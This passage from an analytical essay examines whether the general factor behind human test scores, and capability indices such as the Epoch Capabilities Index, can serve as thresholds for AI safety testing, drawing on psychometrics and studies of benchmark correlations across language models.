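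Some of these errors may start with the choice of test. In *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, Ibrahim and Cheng (2025) question five assumptions, including that researchers should evaluate language models on benchmarks originally meant for people. They also analysed hundreds of thousands of research articles and found that describing language models in human terms was common and becoming more so.

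Anthropofabulation, auxiliary oversight and mechanistic chauvinism all lead evaluators to underrate a model, so a safety test can miss a danger. Evaluators can also underrate people, as Ayumu's case shows. If the people in a comparison haven't practiced the task, a model may seem further ahead of them than it is.

### Which people?

"Human-level" can mean the level of a typical person, of the best person in each field, or of people working with tools and institutions. These are very different levels of ability.

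| People in the comparison | "Human-level" chess | "Human-level" memory for digits |
|---|---|---|
| A typical adult | Holds its own against a casual player | Repeats about seven digits |
| The best person in the field | Holds its own against Magnus Carlsen | Recalls 1,467 binary digits after five minutes' study |
| People with tools | Holds its own against a player who can consult the best chess program | Matches a photograph of the page |

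Part of the disagreement between LeCun and Hassabis comes from this ambiguity. LeCun's remarks about chess concern the unaided brain, while people built the Boeing 747 using tools and institutions. Hassabis has elsewhere defined AGI as a system able to do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do", as quoted by Goldfeder and colleagues. This could mean the tasks that a typical person can do, or every task that at least one person can do, a standard that nobody alive would meet.

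People with tools also perform better as the tools improve. If the player in the table may consult the program being tested, the program can never outperform people with tools. Evaluators therefore have to specify which tools are allowed, as OpenAI does when it measures uplift against the tools of 2021.

Majumdar concludes that "human-level" has no fixed reference point, because people differ in ability, culture, education and access to tools. This is true of the phrase on its own, but an evaluator can set a reference point by specifying the group, the tasks and the tools. These choices greatly affect what a threshold detects. A model that knows as much genetics as a typical adult would be useless to a team of geneticists. A model as good as the best person in each of a dozen fields would give a single user a range of expertise that otherwise takes a large organisation to assemble.

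## The general factor in human test scores and what it does not show

Human abilities are uneven but related. People who score above average on a vocabulary test also tend to score above average on tests of memory, arithmetic and mental rotation (picturing how an object would look from another angle). Psychologists call this pattern, in which scores on different mental tests all correlate positively, the positive manifold. Hundreds of studies have found it, and *Process Overlap Theory* (Kovacs and Conway, 2016) suggests that it may be the most replicated result in psychology.

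The pattern seems to support the prediction, from the LessWrong post on capabilities, that an AI system's abilities will develop together. But the pattern could have several causes, and some of them would not justify that conclusion.

### Spearman's general factor

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman compared schoolboys' results in four subjects, their musical talent, and their ability to tell two nearly identical tones apart. He calculated the correlation between each pair of these six measures. A correlation is 1 when two sets of scores match perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. All 15 correlations were positive, ranging from 0.40 to 0.83.

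They were also orderly. If one subject correlated more strongly than another with French, it usually did so with everything else, and often by about the same ratio:

| | French | Music | Pitch | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with classics | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Correlation with English | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| Ratio | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.22 | 1.09 |

Spearman concluded that all these activities drew on "some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)". He later called it g, for the general factor. His model is:

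score = loading × g + a part specific to the test

Scores and g are on a scale with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The loading is the correlation between the test and g. Because the specific parts are unrelated to g and to each other, two tests have only g in common, and their correlation is the product of their loadings. Three tests with loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 therefore have these correlations:

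- first and second: 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56
- first and third: 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48
- second and third: 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42

Researchers work in the other direction and calculate loadings from correlations. Here the square of the first loading is 0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42 = 0.64, so the loading is 0.8, and g accounts for 64% of the variation in scores on the first test. This is a simple case of factor analysis, which summarises many correlations with a few unobserved variables called factors.

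Almost any three positive correlations fit the model, so checking it requires at least four tests. If the fourth test has a loading of 0.5, its correlations with the other three should be 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30. Multiplying the correlation of tests 1 and 2 by that of tests 3 and 4 (0.56 × 0.30) should then give the same result, 0.168, as multiplying the correlation of tests 1 and 3 by that of tests 2 and 4 (0.48 × 0.35).

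In larger sets of tests, some pairs, such as vocabulary and reading comprehension, correlated more strongly with each other than their loadings on g would predict. Psychologists responded by adding factors for groups of similar tests and keeping g above them, as in the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory that Hendrycks and colleagues used to define AGI. In these models, g usually accounts for 40% to 50% of the variation in scores across a diverse set of tests.

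### The same numbers without a general ability

*A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence* (Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn, 2009) reports that the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson realised as early as 1914 that the data did not require a general ability. He supposed that the mind has a very large number of small, independent processes, which he called bonds, and that each test uses a random sample of them. Two tests would then correlate because their samples share some bonds.

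Thomson (1951), in *The Factorial Analysis of Human Ability*, derived the size of the correlation. Suppose there are N equally important processes, and two tests use shares p₁ and p₂ of them. The most likely number in common is p₁ × p₂ × N. To get the correlation, divide this overlap by the square root of the product of the two sample sizes:

correlation = p₁p₂N / √(p₁N × p₂N) = √(p₁p₂)

With 10,000 processes and shares of 0.64, 0.49 and 0.36, the three tests use 6,400, 4,900 and 3,600 processes. The correlations are the same as before:

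| Tests | Processes in common | Correlation in Thomson's model | Correlation in Spearman's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First and second | 3,136 | √(0.64 × 0.49) = 0.56 | 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 |
| First and third | 2,304 | √(0.64 × 0.36) = 0.48 | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 |
| Second and third | 1,764 | √(0.49 × 0.36) = 0.42 | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 |

In Spearman's model, 0.64 is the fraction of the variation in the first test that comes from g, while in Thomson's it is the fraction of the mind's processes that the test uses. The correlations alone do not show which model is right. Thomson thought psychologists could use either model for calculation, but that "we cannot keep both as realities". A century after his first papers, *Measuring mental capacity* (2013) compared an updated version of his model with Spearman's and found the two statistically indistinguishable, although they imply very different accounts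 of how the brain works.

The two models differ in what can happen when training strengthens something the first two tests have in common. In Spearman's model that can only be g, so scores on the third test rise too. In Thomson's model, about 2,007 of the 3,136 processes common to the first two tests play no part in the third, so training could strengthen only those and leave the third score unchanged.

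Thomson's model also has difficulties. *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) lists three that the psychologists Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck raised. Some very narrow tests have high loadings on g, although they should use few processes. Scores for repeating digits forwards and for repeating them backwards correlate only modestly, while scores on some tests that look unrelated correlate strongly. Brain damage sometimes causes a very specific impairment, whereas damage to widely used processes should affect many abilities.

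Tredoux (2025) raises a more basic objection in *A Gaggle of g's*. He argues that if every process can contribute to any test, each one is already a small piece of general ability, so Thomson assumed g in pieces instead of explaining it away. Tredoux also asks how a mind would divide a problem among thousands of processes and combine the partial solutions, which Thomson never worked out. But even if Thomson's processes are pieces of general ability, they differ from a single g because they can change separately.

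### Mutualism and process overlap

Two later theories replace Thomson's random samples with more specific mechanisms. In the first, van der Maas and colleagues' mutualism, abilities help each other grow. A better short-term memory helps a child learn new strategies, and better strategies help the child use memory more efficiently. Van der Maas and colleagues compare the mind to a lake. A lake with clean water may also have healthy plants and fish because each helps the others, without any single "lake factor" behind them.

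In the model, each ability grows according to this equation:

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ, summed over all other abilities j

- xᵢ is the current level of ability i, and dxᵢ/dt is how fast it is changing.
- aᵢ is its growth rate.
- Kᵢ is the level it would reach without help, which depends on resources such as the size of the relevant brain system.
- Mᵢⱼ is how much ability j helps ability i.

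Growth stops when xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ, so each ability ends at its own limit plus the help it gets from the others. The researchers simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities each. The limits averaged 3, and a person with a high limit for one ability was no more likely to have a high limit for another. With every M at zero, the final abilities were uncorrelated. With every M at 0.05, a typical ability reached 12, because 3 + 15 × 0.05 × 12 = 12. The correlations between abilities rose to about 0.5, and a single factor fitted the data well.

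Nothing in the simulation corresponds to that factor. One simulated person may score well because of high limits for memory and another because of high limits for language. The model also fits the finding that test results in the first three years of life barely predict results at 18, since the abilities' final levels do not depend on their starting levels. But a simulation can only show that abilities strengthening one another is enough to produce a positive manifold, and human development may work differently.

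Kovacs and Conway's process overlap theory explains the correlations between test scores by mental bottlenecks. Almost every test requires some executive processes, such as keeping a goal in mind and suppressing a tempting wrong answer, as well as processes specific to its subject, such as verbal or spatial ones. Strength in one kind of process cannot make up for weakness in the other, so the probabilities of success multiply. Someone who manages the executive part of a problem half the time and the verbal part 90% of the time solves 45% of verbal problems, and perfect verbal skill would raise that only to 50%. If the same person is equally good at spatial processes, the executive bottleneck will limit their spatial score as well.

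Kovacs and Conway review experiments by the neuroscientist John Duncan and his colleagues that show what such a bottleneck might look like. Participants watched two streams of letters and digits and read out the letters from one of them. Late in each trial, a symbol indicated which stream to follow from then on. Nearly everyone who scored the equivalent of an IQ below 85 on a reasoning test failed to act on the symbol, while almost nobody who scored above 100 failed. Those who failed could still recite the rule afterwards, so they had understood it but had not kept it in mind during the task.

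In this theory, g summarises other variables without causing them, much as socioeconomic status summarises income, education and occupation. Kovacs and Conway (2019) call the usual account an "illusion of explanation" because it makes a purely statistical result look like a psychological cause. But they accept narrower abilities, such as verbal and spatial ability, as real causes of test scores.

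### Gould, Shalizi and the defenders of g

The biologist Stephen Jay Gould made the best-known attack on g in his 1981 book *The Mismeasure of Man*. He accused Spearman and his followers of reification, or treating a mathematical abstraction as a thing in the head. He also pointed out that researchers can describe the same correlations with different sets of factors. The American psychologist Louis Thurstone had done so with several separate "primary mental abilities" and no dominant general one, and there was no mathematical reason to prefer Spearman's description.

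Later findings weakened the second argument more than the first. Thurstone originally treated the abilities he identified as unrelated, but they turned out to correlate. Once psychologists allowed for that, they could extract a general factor from the correlations. Tredoux answers the charge of reification by saying that it is unclear what the offence is, and that Thomson reified thousands of processes where Spearman reified one. This is a fair answer to anyone who believes Thomson's processes exist, but it does not help to establish g, because a critic can hold that the cause of the correlations is unknown.

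When all the correlations in a set of tests are positive, factor analysis always yields a general factor on which every test has a positive loading. This follows from algebra, whatever the tests measure. In *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007), the statistician Cosma Shalizi generated random positive correlations for five imaginary tests a thousand times. On average, one factor accounted for 47% of the variation, which is within the range psychologists report for real tests.

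He then built a version of Thomson's model with 11 tests, 1,000 simulated people and 2,766 independent abilities, only three of which contributed to every test. In the first run, one factor accounted for 48% of the variation, and the data passed a standard statistical check for having a single factor. That percentage was unusually high, as the average over a thousand repetitions was 29%, but the model still produced a seemingly important general factor without a general cause.

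Shalizi did not claim to have disproved g. He compared factor analysis to a stopped clock, which may show the right time but gives no evidence of what time it is. He also conceded that his simulated abilities were not a serious model of thought. They fitted a single factor too well, since real intelligence tests fail the check that his data passed. A participant in a LessWrong discussion of the essay, also titled *g, a statistical myth*, said the argument would have been more convincing with a credible rival theory that fitted the data and contained nothing like g. Mutualism and process overlap are attempts at such a theory, and both can produce the group factors that Thomson's simplest model lacks.

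One of the two main pieces of evidence that defenders of g have is that it replicates. Factors from different sets of tests are almost identical statistically, as long as each set is diverse. If g were an accident of which tests were chosen, it should change with the tests.

However, Thomson's model also predicts agreement between test batteries. Suppose two batteries each have ten tests, and every test uses a random half of a common pool of processes. Most processes then contribute several times to each battery's total, and the two totals correlate at about 0.91. Replication across batteries therefore rules out g depending on a few peculiar tests, but it does not distinguish a single ability from a large common pool of processes. Kovacs and Conway add that g-factors from different batteries have different correlates in the brain, despite being nearly interchangeable statistically, which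 is hard to reconcile with a single biological source.

The other piece of evidence is that IQ scores, which closely track g, help predict school results and success at work. The *Introduction to the Special Section on Cognitive Abilities* (2004) describes a wide consensus that g is at the top of a hierarchy of abilities, and reports that measuring more specific abilities improves long-term forecasts of important social outcomes. Shalizi doubts that the predictions are as strong as many people believe, but accepts for the sake of argument that IQ helps forecast university grades and salaries.

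A forecast can be useful without identifying a cause. Shalizi suggests that a score combining IQ, physical fitness and good looks might predict success in life better than IQ alone, but nobody would take that score for a single trait. If abilities correlate in the population that job applicants come from, a broad test gives an employer reasonable evidence about skills the employer has not tested. The employer needs the correlations to hold for these applicants, but does not need to know why they hold.

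### Differences between people and changes within one

A factor describes how people differ, so it may not describe how any one of them thinks. Kovacs and Conway imagine the last survivor of a meteor strike, who would still have mental abilities and limits but no g, because there would be nobody left to differ from. They draw on the psychometrician Peter Molenaar, who argued that such factors do not translate directly into processes inside a person. They also draw on Denny Borsboom, another psychometrician, who argued that anyone who treats a factor as a cause must claim that it refers to something real.

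Two measures can be related one way across people and the opposite way within each person. In a group of typists, for example, the fastest may make the fewest errors because they have had the most practice, yet each typist makes more errors when typing faster than usual. A researcher who studied only the group would therefore be wrong to advise a typist to speed up to make fewer errors.

Some of the evidence about mental abilities comes from brain injuries. Damage to one area can impair spatial ability but leave verbal ability intact, and damage to another can do the reverse. If a person used one general ability for both, neither pattern should occur. Defenders of g can reply that the damage affects only the specific abilities below g. Jensen, a leading defender, agreed that g is "not a mental or cognitive process" and proposed that it reflects differences in the speed of mental operations.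 Researchers have looked for physical properties that might account for g, but one promising candidate, the condition of the brain's white matter, explains only about 10% of the variation in g.

Abilities can also change separately over time. Average scores on intelligence tests rose during the twentieth century, a trend known as the Flynn effect. On Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test of reasoning about visual patterns, the gains were as large as 15 IQ points in a generation. On vocabulary and mental arithmetic, they were only two or three points in half a century. Raven's test and vocabulary both have high loadings on g, so someone who relied on the correlation between them would have expected both to rise. Some defenders of g say the gains had nothing to do with it. That would keep the theory intact, but it would also mean that a large rise in one ability can leave another almost unchanged.

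### When a test measures different things

Comparing two populations also requires measurement invariance, which means that people with the same level of the ability have the same chance of each score, whichever population they belong to. Without it, a difference in scores may have nothing to do with the ability.

Kovacs and Conway describe a puzzle in which the solver has to find the rule behind a grid of coloured shapes and choose the missing shape. Three of the possible answers differ only in colour. Suppose two people take a test of 30 such puzzles and work out the rule every time. The one with normal colour vision scores 30. The other is completely colour-blind and has to guess among the three answers, so their expected score is 10. The 20-point gap measures colour vision, since both people reason equally well.

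A study of only people with normal vision would not reveal the problem. The puzzles require colour vision, but since everyone in the study has it, it causes no differences in their scores and does not appear as a factor. Researchers could correctly conclude from a factor analysis that the test measures reasoning in this group, but that conclusion would be wrong for colour-blind people.

Successful prediction does not establish invariance. Shalizi cites work by the psychologist Roger Millsap showing that if two groups really differ in an ability, an unbiased but imperfect test of it should generally predict outcomes differently in each group.

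Suppose the true averages are 100 in one group and 90 in the other, and 20% of the variation in scores within each group is random error. A member of the first group who scores 100 has an expected true level of 100. A member of the second group with the same score was probably a little lucky, and has an expected true level of 90 + 0.8 × 10 = 98. If job performance depends only on the true level, the same score should predict slightly worse performance in the second group. So if the groups really do differ, identical predictions would be a reason to suspect the test.

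The people in these examples at least have similar brains, but invariance is much harder to assume between a person and a computer program. Repeating digits backwards tests a person's working memory because its capacity is small. A program that stores the list and reads it in reverse gets a perfect score at any length. That score is no evidence that the program can reason, even though people who do well on the same task tend to reason better.

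### Abilities in a system built differently

Every explanation of the positive manifold relies on a fact about people. Spearman's requires a property that affects all of a person's abilities, and Jensen's version requires differences in mental speed. Mutualism depends on how abilities develop together through childhood, and process overlap theory depends on the limits of human attention. Thomson also cited Bronson Price's argument that choice of partner could produce the correlations. If people who are good at many things tend to have children with each other, separate abilities will become correlated in their descendants even if the abilities have independent genetic causes.

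A machine may have none of these features. Its designers can improve one skill without waiting for the others to develop, and can give the machine a separate program for arithmetic or memory. The positive correlations among human test scores therefore do not show that a machine's abilities must rise together.

AI skills that depend on the same training or computing resources could still improve together, for reasons that have no counterpart in people. Factor analyses can test whether scores correlate across AI models, but Thomson's problem applies to those correlations too. If a developer trains one model heavily in chemistry, a correlation between chemistry and planning across many models does not establish whether that model will also get better at planning.

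## The general factor across AI models and the indices built on it

Researchers have repeated Spearman's analysis on AI, with models in place of schoolboys and benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) in place of school subjects. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, and the general factor is usually stronger than it is in people.

### What the factor analyses found

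Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, describes two early studies. In one of them, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Ryan Burnell, Andrew Conway (who co-wrote process overlap theory) and others found three related factors, which they called comprehension, reasoning and language modelling. Comprehension correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of a model's size. With only 29 models, the analysis fitted the data poorly.

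David Ilić and Gilles Gignac (2024) started with 3,862 AI models from a public leaderboard and cut them to 591, partly to remove near-duplicates. They tried to group the benchmarks by the abilities in the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, but no statistical model based on that grouping fitted acceptably. One factor accounted for about 66% of the variation in scores. They described this factor as achievement rather than intelligence because it seemed to reflect accumulated knowledge more than skill with unfamiliar problems.

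Later studies used other collections of scores. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (Federiakin, 2025) analysed two versions of the same public leaderboard, and Kearns used 19 reasoning tasks from the newer version. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) used results from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) collected published scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, but only 19 had scores on all five main benchmarks.

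| Study | Models | Benchmarks or tasks | Variation due to the largest factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and others | 29 | 34 | 33% of the shared variation |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Federiakin, older leaderboard | 3,792 | 6 | 77% |
| Federiakin, newer leaderboard | 1,543 | 6 | 54% |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 72% of the shared variation |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
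| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

The two figures for Federiakin are averages of the squared loadings, with scores on the newer leaderboard corrected for guessing. Percentages of "shared variation" exclude variation specific to a single test, so they are not comparable with the other percentages.

The number of tests matters too. If every pair of K tests has the same correlation r, the largest component accounts for this share of the variation:

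share = (1 + (K − 1) × r) / K

If r is 0.5, the share is 60% for five tests and 52.5% for twenty. Krakauer's 90% is therefore slightly higher than it would be with more benchmarks.

A large general factor may still be an inadequate summary of models' scores. On the older leaderboard, Federiakin found that a single factor fitted badly, with an error measure of 0.30, where anything above 0.08 counts as poor. Once the general factor was removed, models that did better at choosing a sensible ending for a passage tended to do worse on questions that tempt people into common misconceptions, with a correlation of −0.56.

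### Why a strong factor can appear without a general ability

Newer models are usually larger and train on more data, which raises their scores on almost everything. Most developers also train the same type of neural network on overlapping collections of internet text. Benchmark choice adds to the effect because people test skills they value, such as mathematics and programming, and companies then work to improve those scores. Krakauer points out that psychologists do not face this feedback between test and test taker.

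Release date alone could produce a large general factor. If date accounted for 60% of the variation in each of five benchmarks, and the scores were otherwise unrelated, any two benchmarks would correlate at 0.6. The largest component would then account for (1 + 4 × 0.6) / 5 = 68% of the variation. This case is realistic, because date accounted for 47% to 72% of the variation in Krakauer's data, depending on the benchmark.

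Researchers can test this explanation by subtracting the part of each score that release date predicts and correlating what is left. If date were the only cause, the remaining correlations would be close to zero. When Krakauer did this, all ten correlations among the five benchmarks stayed positive, and the largest component's share of the variance fell only from 90% to 77%, so release date explains only part of the factor. But models released in the same month can still differ greatly in size and training budget, and those differences may explain the remaining 77%.

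Kearns controlled for size, measured by a model's number of parameters (the values that training adjusts). The average correlation between the 19 tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Kearns then proposed an alternative to the plain factor model, the "structured capabilities model", which has two stages:

- capability = weight × log(size) + a part that size does not explain
- score = loading × capability + error specific to the task

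The model includes several capabilities, each with its own weight. It also transforms the scores to allow for an S-shaped relationship, in which scores rise slowly near the level of guessing, faster in the middle and slowly again near 100%.

A plain factor analysis of the tasks produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the shared variation. The structured model instead produced three substantial factors, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. The first was most closely related to simple counting and parsing, the second to reasoning and understanding things like sarcasm, and the third to tracking changes over many steps. Kearns concluded that the dominant factor had stood in for the size of the AI models.

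The results don't fully support that conclusion. Kearns also ran a version that transformed the scores but left out model size, and its three factors split the variation almost identically, into 41%, 37% and 14%. The transformation therefore seems to have broken up the dominant factor, with little contribution from size. All three new factors rise with size, and the statistical model allows them to correlate, so there could be a general factor above them, as there turned out to be above Thurstone's "primary mental abilities".

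Model size also predicted scores much less accurately than the capability estimates did. Kearns hid one task at a time and predicted the best models' scores on it from the other 18 tasks. The average squared error was 1.16 for the structured model and 1.47 for an older method based on principal components, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Predictions from size alone had an error of 3.56, so the general factor reflects more than the number of parameters.

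Neither study controlled for size, date and training data together, so they don't show how much of the factor would remain with all three held constant. The cause of the factor matters to a safety team mainly because it determines when scores will stop rising together. If they rise together because developers enlarge their models and train them on a wide range of material, a general score will be a fair guide to models built that way, but not to one trained for a speciality.

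### Has the factor weakened?

Krakauer argues that specialisation has already begun to weaken the factor. Among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, when most companies were simply building larger models, the largest component accounted for 92% of the variation on the five benchmarks. The figure was 77% among seven models released between April and September 2024. Krakauer reports 64% for later models, which reason at length before they answer, but had to drop one benchmark for that calculation.

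The last figure comes from only four models, too few to test for significance. In the earlier periods, a standard check against randomly shuffled data supported only one factor. More than half of Krakauer's full table of scores is empty, and some correlations in the wider set could be based on as few as five models.

The fall from 92% to 77% may also be due to higher scores, which rose from an average of 59% to 80% between the two periods. As models approach full marks on a benchmark, the differences between their scores shrink and chance accounts for more of what remains. This lowers the correlations even if the models' abilities are as closely related as before.

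Krakauer's other evidence for specialisation is that, with the largest component removed, seven of the ten correlations turn negative, with an average of −0.24. He interprets this as models gaining one skill at the expense of another. But removing the component would produce nearly the same average by arithmetic alone. When five benchmarks contribute almost equally to the component, as these do, each model's five remaining scores must add up to roughly zero, so a model that is above its own average on one benchmark has to be below it on others. Five equally variable quantities that always sum to zero have an average correlation of −0.25.

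Among those correlations, competition mathematics and graduate-level science stayed positively related at 0.59, as did school arithmetic and programming at 0.53. This suggests that some skills group together below the general factor, at least among these 19 models.

### Human tests given to models

If the general factor in models were the same as g, tests that load strongly on g should also track general ability in models. Haznitrama and colleagues adapted three psychological tests for ten models: Raven's matrices, a search for hidden tokens that requires remembering which boxes are empty, and a card-sorting game whose rule changes without warning. Across the models, average scores on the three tests correlated at 0.86 with average scores on 11 ordinary benchmarks.

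Raven's matrices, one of the best measures of g in people, were an exception. In their original picture form, they correlated at only 0.09 with the benchmark average. With ten models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7, so this does not establish that the two are unrelated. Still, no one should assume that a test that measures g well in people does so in models.

On the token search, low scores also pointed to limited memory in people but trouble using images in models, which is a failure of measurement invariance. People scored 0.90 from memory and 0.98 when they could see a record of their earlier moves. The models always had that record, yet some did badly when the boxes appeared only as a picture. GPT-5 scored 0.63 on one such version and 0.99 once a text description was added.

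In *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation*, Reddy (2025) makes the stronger claim that applying the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory to language models is a category error. Reddy tested models on four of the theory's abilities and marked the answers both by exact match with the expected words and by asking another model to judge them. The two sets of marks correlated at only 0.175.

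This is weak evidence about minds, because exact matching marks a correct answer wrong if it is a full sentence. The study does show that careless marking can ruin a test, whether people or models take it. The results also contradict each other. Reddy describes a model that correctly names the capital of France in a long sentence and gets zero for exact match, yet the paper reports that every model scored 100% for exact match on this kind of question.

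### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

A capability index turns the general factor into a number people can track over time. The best known, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from the research group Epoch AI, combines scores from more than 40 benchmarks. A simple average would not work because few models have been tested on all of them, and old benchmarks become useless once every new model gets nearly full marks.

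Epoch instead assumes that each model has a single capability, much as a chess player has a rating. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* explains that each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, which describes how quickly scores rise as models improve. The formula is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), where x = slope × (model capability − benchmark difficulty)

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty has an expected score of 50%. The expected score is 73% if x is 1, 88% if x is 2, and 27% if x is −1. Extra terms allow for guessing and for faulty questions.

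Epoch estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by searching for the values that come closest to reproducing all the published scores. Two benchmarks with no models in common can still be compared if each shares models with a third. For example, if an old model took benchmarks A and B, and a new model took B and C, their scores on B show how far apart the models are. Combined with the scores on A and C, that gap shows how much harder C is than A.

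The formula depends only on differences, so the scale's zero and unit are arbitrary. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) notes that Epoch first gave GPT-5 a score of 2.7 and now gives it 150, although the model did not change. Epoch AI warns that a score is useful only for comparing models. Two models with the same score count as equally capable.

A tie on the index means that the formula predicts the same score for both models on every benchmark. Their actual scores can be far apart. Suppose an index consists of three tests with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, and two models get these scores:

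| | Programming | Mathematics | Virology troubleshooting | Average | Index value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 83% | 83% | 53% | 73% | 160 |
| Second model | 63% | 63% | 93% | 73% | 160 |

Because the three tests have the same difficulty and slope, each model's best-fitting capability is the one that predicts its average score. Both models average 73%, which requires x to be 1 and so a capability of 160. The second model is much better at solving the problems that stop a novice in a virology laboratory, but its weaker programming and mathematics offset this in the average.

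With more benchmarks, a single skill has even less effect. If there were 41 tests like these, a model that went from 50% to 90% in virology would raise its average by about one percentage point and its index value by about half a point. If the index contained no virology test, the value would not change.

Epoch AI says the index measures broad capability rather than specific skills, and compares it to an IQ test. Its *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) found a second component that the index does not capture. Models scored highly on this component if they were good at long tasks with tools but weaker at vision and mathematics. The component is called "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models stood out on it. Working with tools over many steps is useful for a cyberattack, so a safety team would have reason to look at this component separately.

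The choice of tests also determines which skills count as general. *A benchmark is a sensor*, a post on LessWrong, describes each benchmark as more sensitive to some capabilities than to others. Scores on a programming test, for example, depend heavily on programming skill and less on mathematical skill. An index with many programming tests will therefore favour models that program well.

### Lewis's objection to the scale

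Epoch AI describes the index as linear, so in theory a 10-point gain should be equally "impressive" anywhere on the scale. Gregory Lewis disputes this, arguing that no measure of AI capability is an interval scale like degrees Celsius, where a rise from 10 to 20 is the same change in temperature as a rise from 20 to 30. In his view, the index can therefore show that one model is better than another but not by how much.

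He divides the problem into two steps, from the scores to whatever the tests measure, and from there to the ability people care about. Because both steps are imprecise, scores can show who is better but not by how much. If one pupil gets six questions out of ten right and another gets four, the first is probably better at mathematics, but that doesn't mean the first is 50% better.

The distances in the ECI come from the S-shaped curve in its formula. On that curve, a rise from 50% to 73% on a benchmark counts the same as a rise from 73% to 88%. On a straight line, the first rise would count about one and a half times as much as the second. The two shapes fit the data almost equally well. Lewis cites Epoch's own comparison, in which the S-shaped curve and a straight line with cut-off ends each explained between 86% and 87% of the variation in scores.

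Lewis thinks the choice of curve matters fairly little overall, since the index values correlate at about 0.97 with the models' rank order. He worries more that the benchmarks change along with the models. The index appears to show faster progress from 2024, when companies began to release reasoning models. Researchers were also publishing many new tests of mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning at that time, and these suited the new models. Lewis calculates that benchmarks from 2024 onwards had slopes about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones, so a given improvement in ability produced a bigger jump in scores.

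Epoch's formula allows for differences in slope, but it can distinguish faster progress from benchmarks with steeper slopes only if every benchmark's curve has the same basic shape. Lewis doubts that chess puzzles, science questions and programming tasks all share one shape. He calls his explanation of the 2024 acceleration far from conclusive, and the same data would fit a real acceleration.

The objection weakens a capability threshold less than it weakens a claim about the pace of progress. A rule that requires extra tests for any model above 170 depends only on how the models are ranked, and stretching or squeezing the scale would leave the same models above the threshold. The distances between scores matter when a company sets a buffer of, for example, five points below a threshold, since five points may be a larger difference in capability on one part of the scale than on another. They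 matter most when a company uses the slope of such an index to judge whether AI research is accelerating, as Anthropic has done.

### How well a general score warns of danger

The best argument for using a general score is that it predicts results on tests that were not used to calculate it. Kearns describes work by Ruan and colleagues (2024), who summarised 77 models' scores on seven benchmarks with three components, the first of which accounted for about 80% of the variation. They used weaker models' results to forecast how stronger models would do on complex tasks outside those benchmarks, and their forecasts were more accurate than those based on model size or computing power.

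Hazardous knowledge follows the same pattern. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) compared a general capability score with results on many safety benchmarks, to find out which benchmarks measured something other than capability. One was a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Models with higher general scores tended to have more of this knowledge, so a company that ignored general scores would be discarding evidence of danger.

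This evidence is of limited use because the test covers written knowledge, not practical help in the laboratory. The result also comes from comparing weak models with strong ones, whereas a safety team usually has to compare strong models with each other.

The second limit can be large. Suppose a general score and a dangerous skill correlate at 0.9 across all models. Among leading models whose general scores have only a quarter of the standard deviation, the correlation would drop to about 0.46 if the variation specific to the skill stayed the same. The general score would then explain about a fifth of the variation in the skill, down from about four-fifths.

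A general factor can leave much of the variation in graduate-level science scores unexplained. The newer leaderboard in Federiakin's study included GPQA, a set of very hard questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The general factor accounted for 71% of the variation in raw GPQA scores but only 43% after a correction for guessing. Much of the rest was probably noise, since a typical model on that leaderboard got about 29% right and guessing would have given 25%. The relationship might be closer for more capable models, but a safety team could not assume so without testing them.

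The index is more useful for deciding when to run a direct test than for replacing one. Suppose a skill has the same correlation of 0.9 with the general score and becomes dangerous at two standard deviations above the average model. The expected level of the skill reaches that threshold when the general score is about 2.2 standard deviations above average, but half of the models with that score would already be past the threshold. If the company began direct testing at a general score 1.4 standard deviations above average, only about one model in twenty with that score would be past it.

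This calculation assumes that the next model resembles those used to calculate the correlation. A developer could train a small model mainly on biology, and its poor results in programming and mathematics would keep its index value low. The developer would need a reason other than the index to test such a model, such as its training data or intended use.

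## Generality as the test of which systems are covered

Google, the European Union and California each limit their main rules on severe AI risks to models that can do many kinds of tasks. A developer that trains a small model mainly on biology may therefore have no duty to test it.

### What counts as general

Google's definition is the vaguest of the three and gives no figure for any of its conditions. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines frontier models as those that "display significant generality", can perform a wide range of tasks, have "high-impact capabilities", and have general abilities close to or above those of other Google models.

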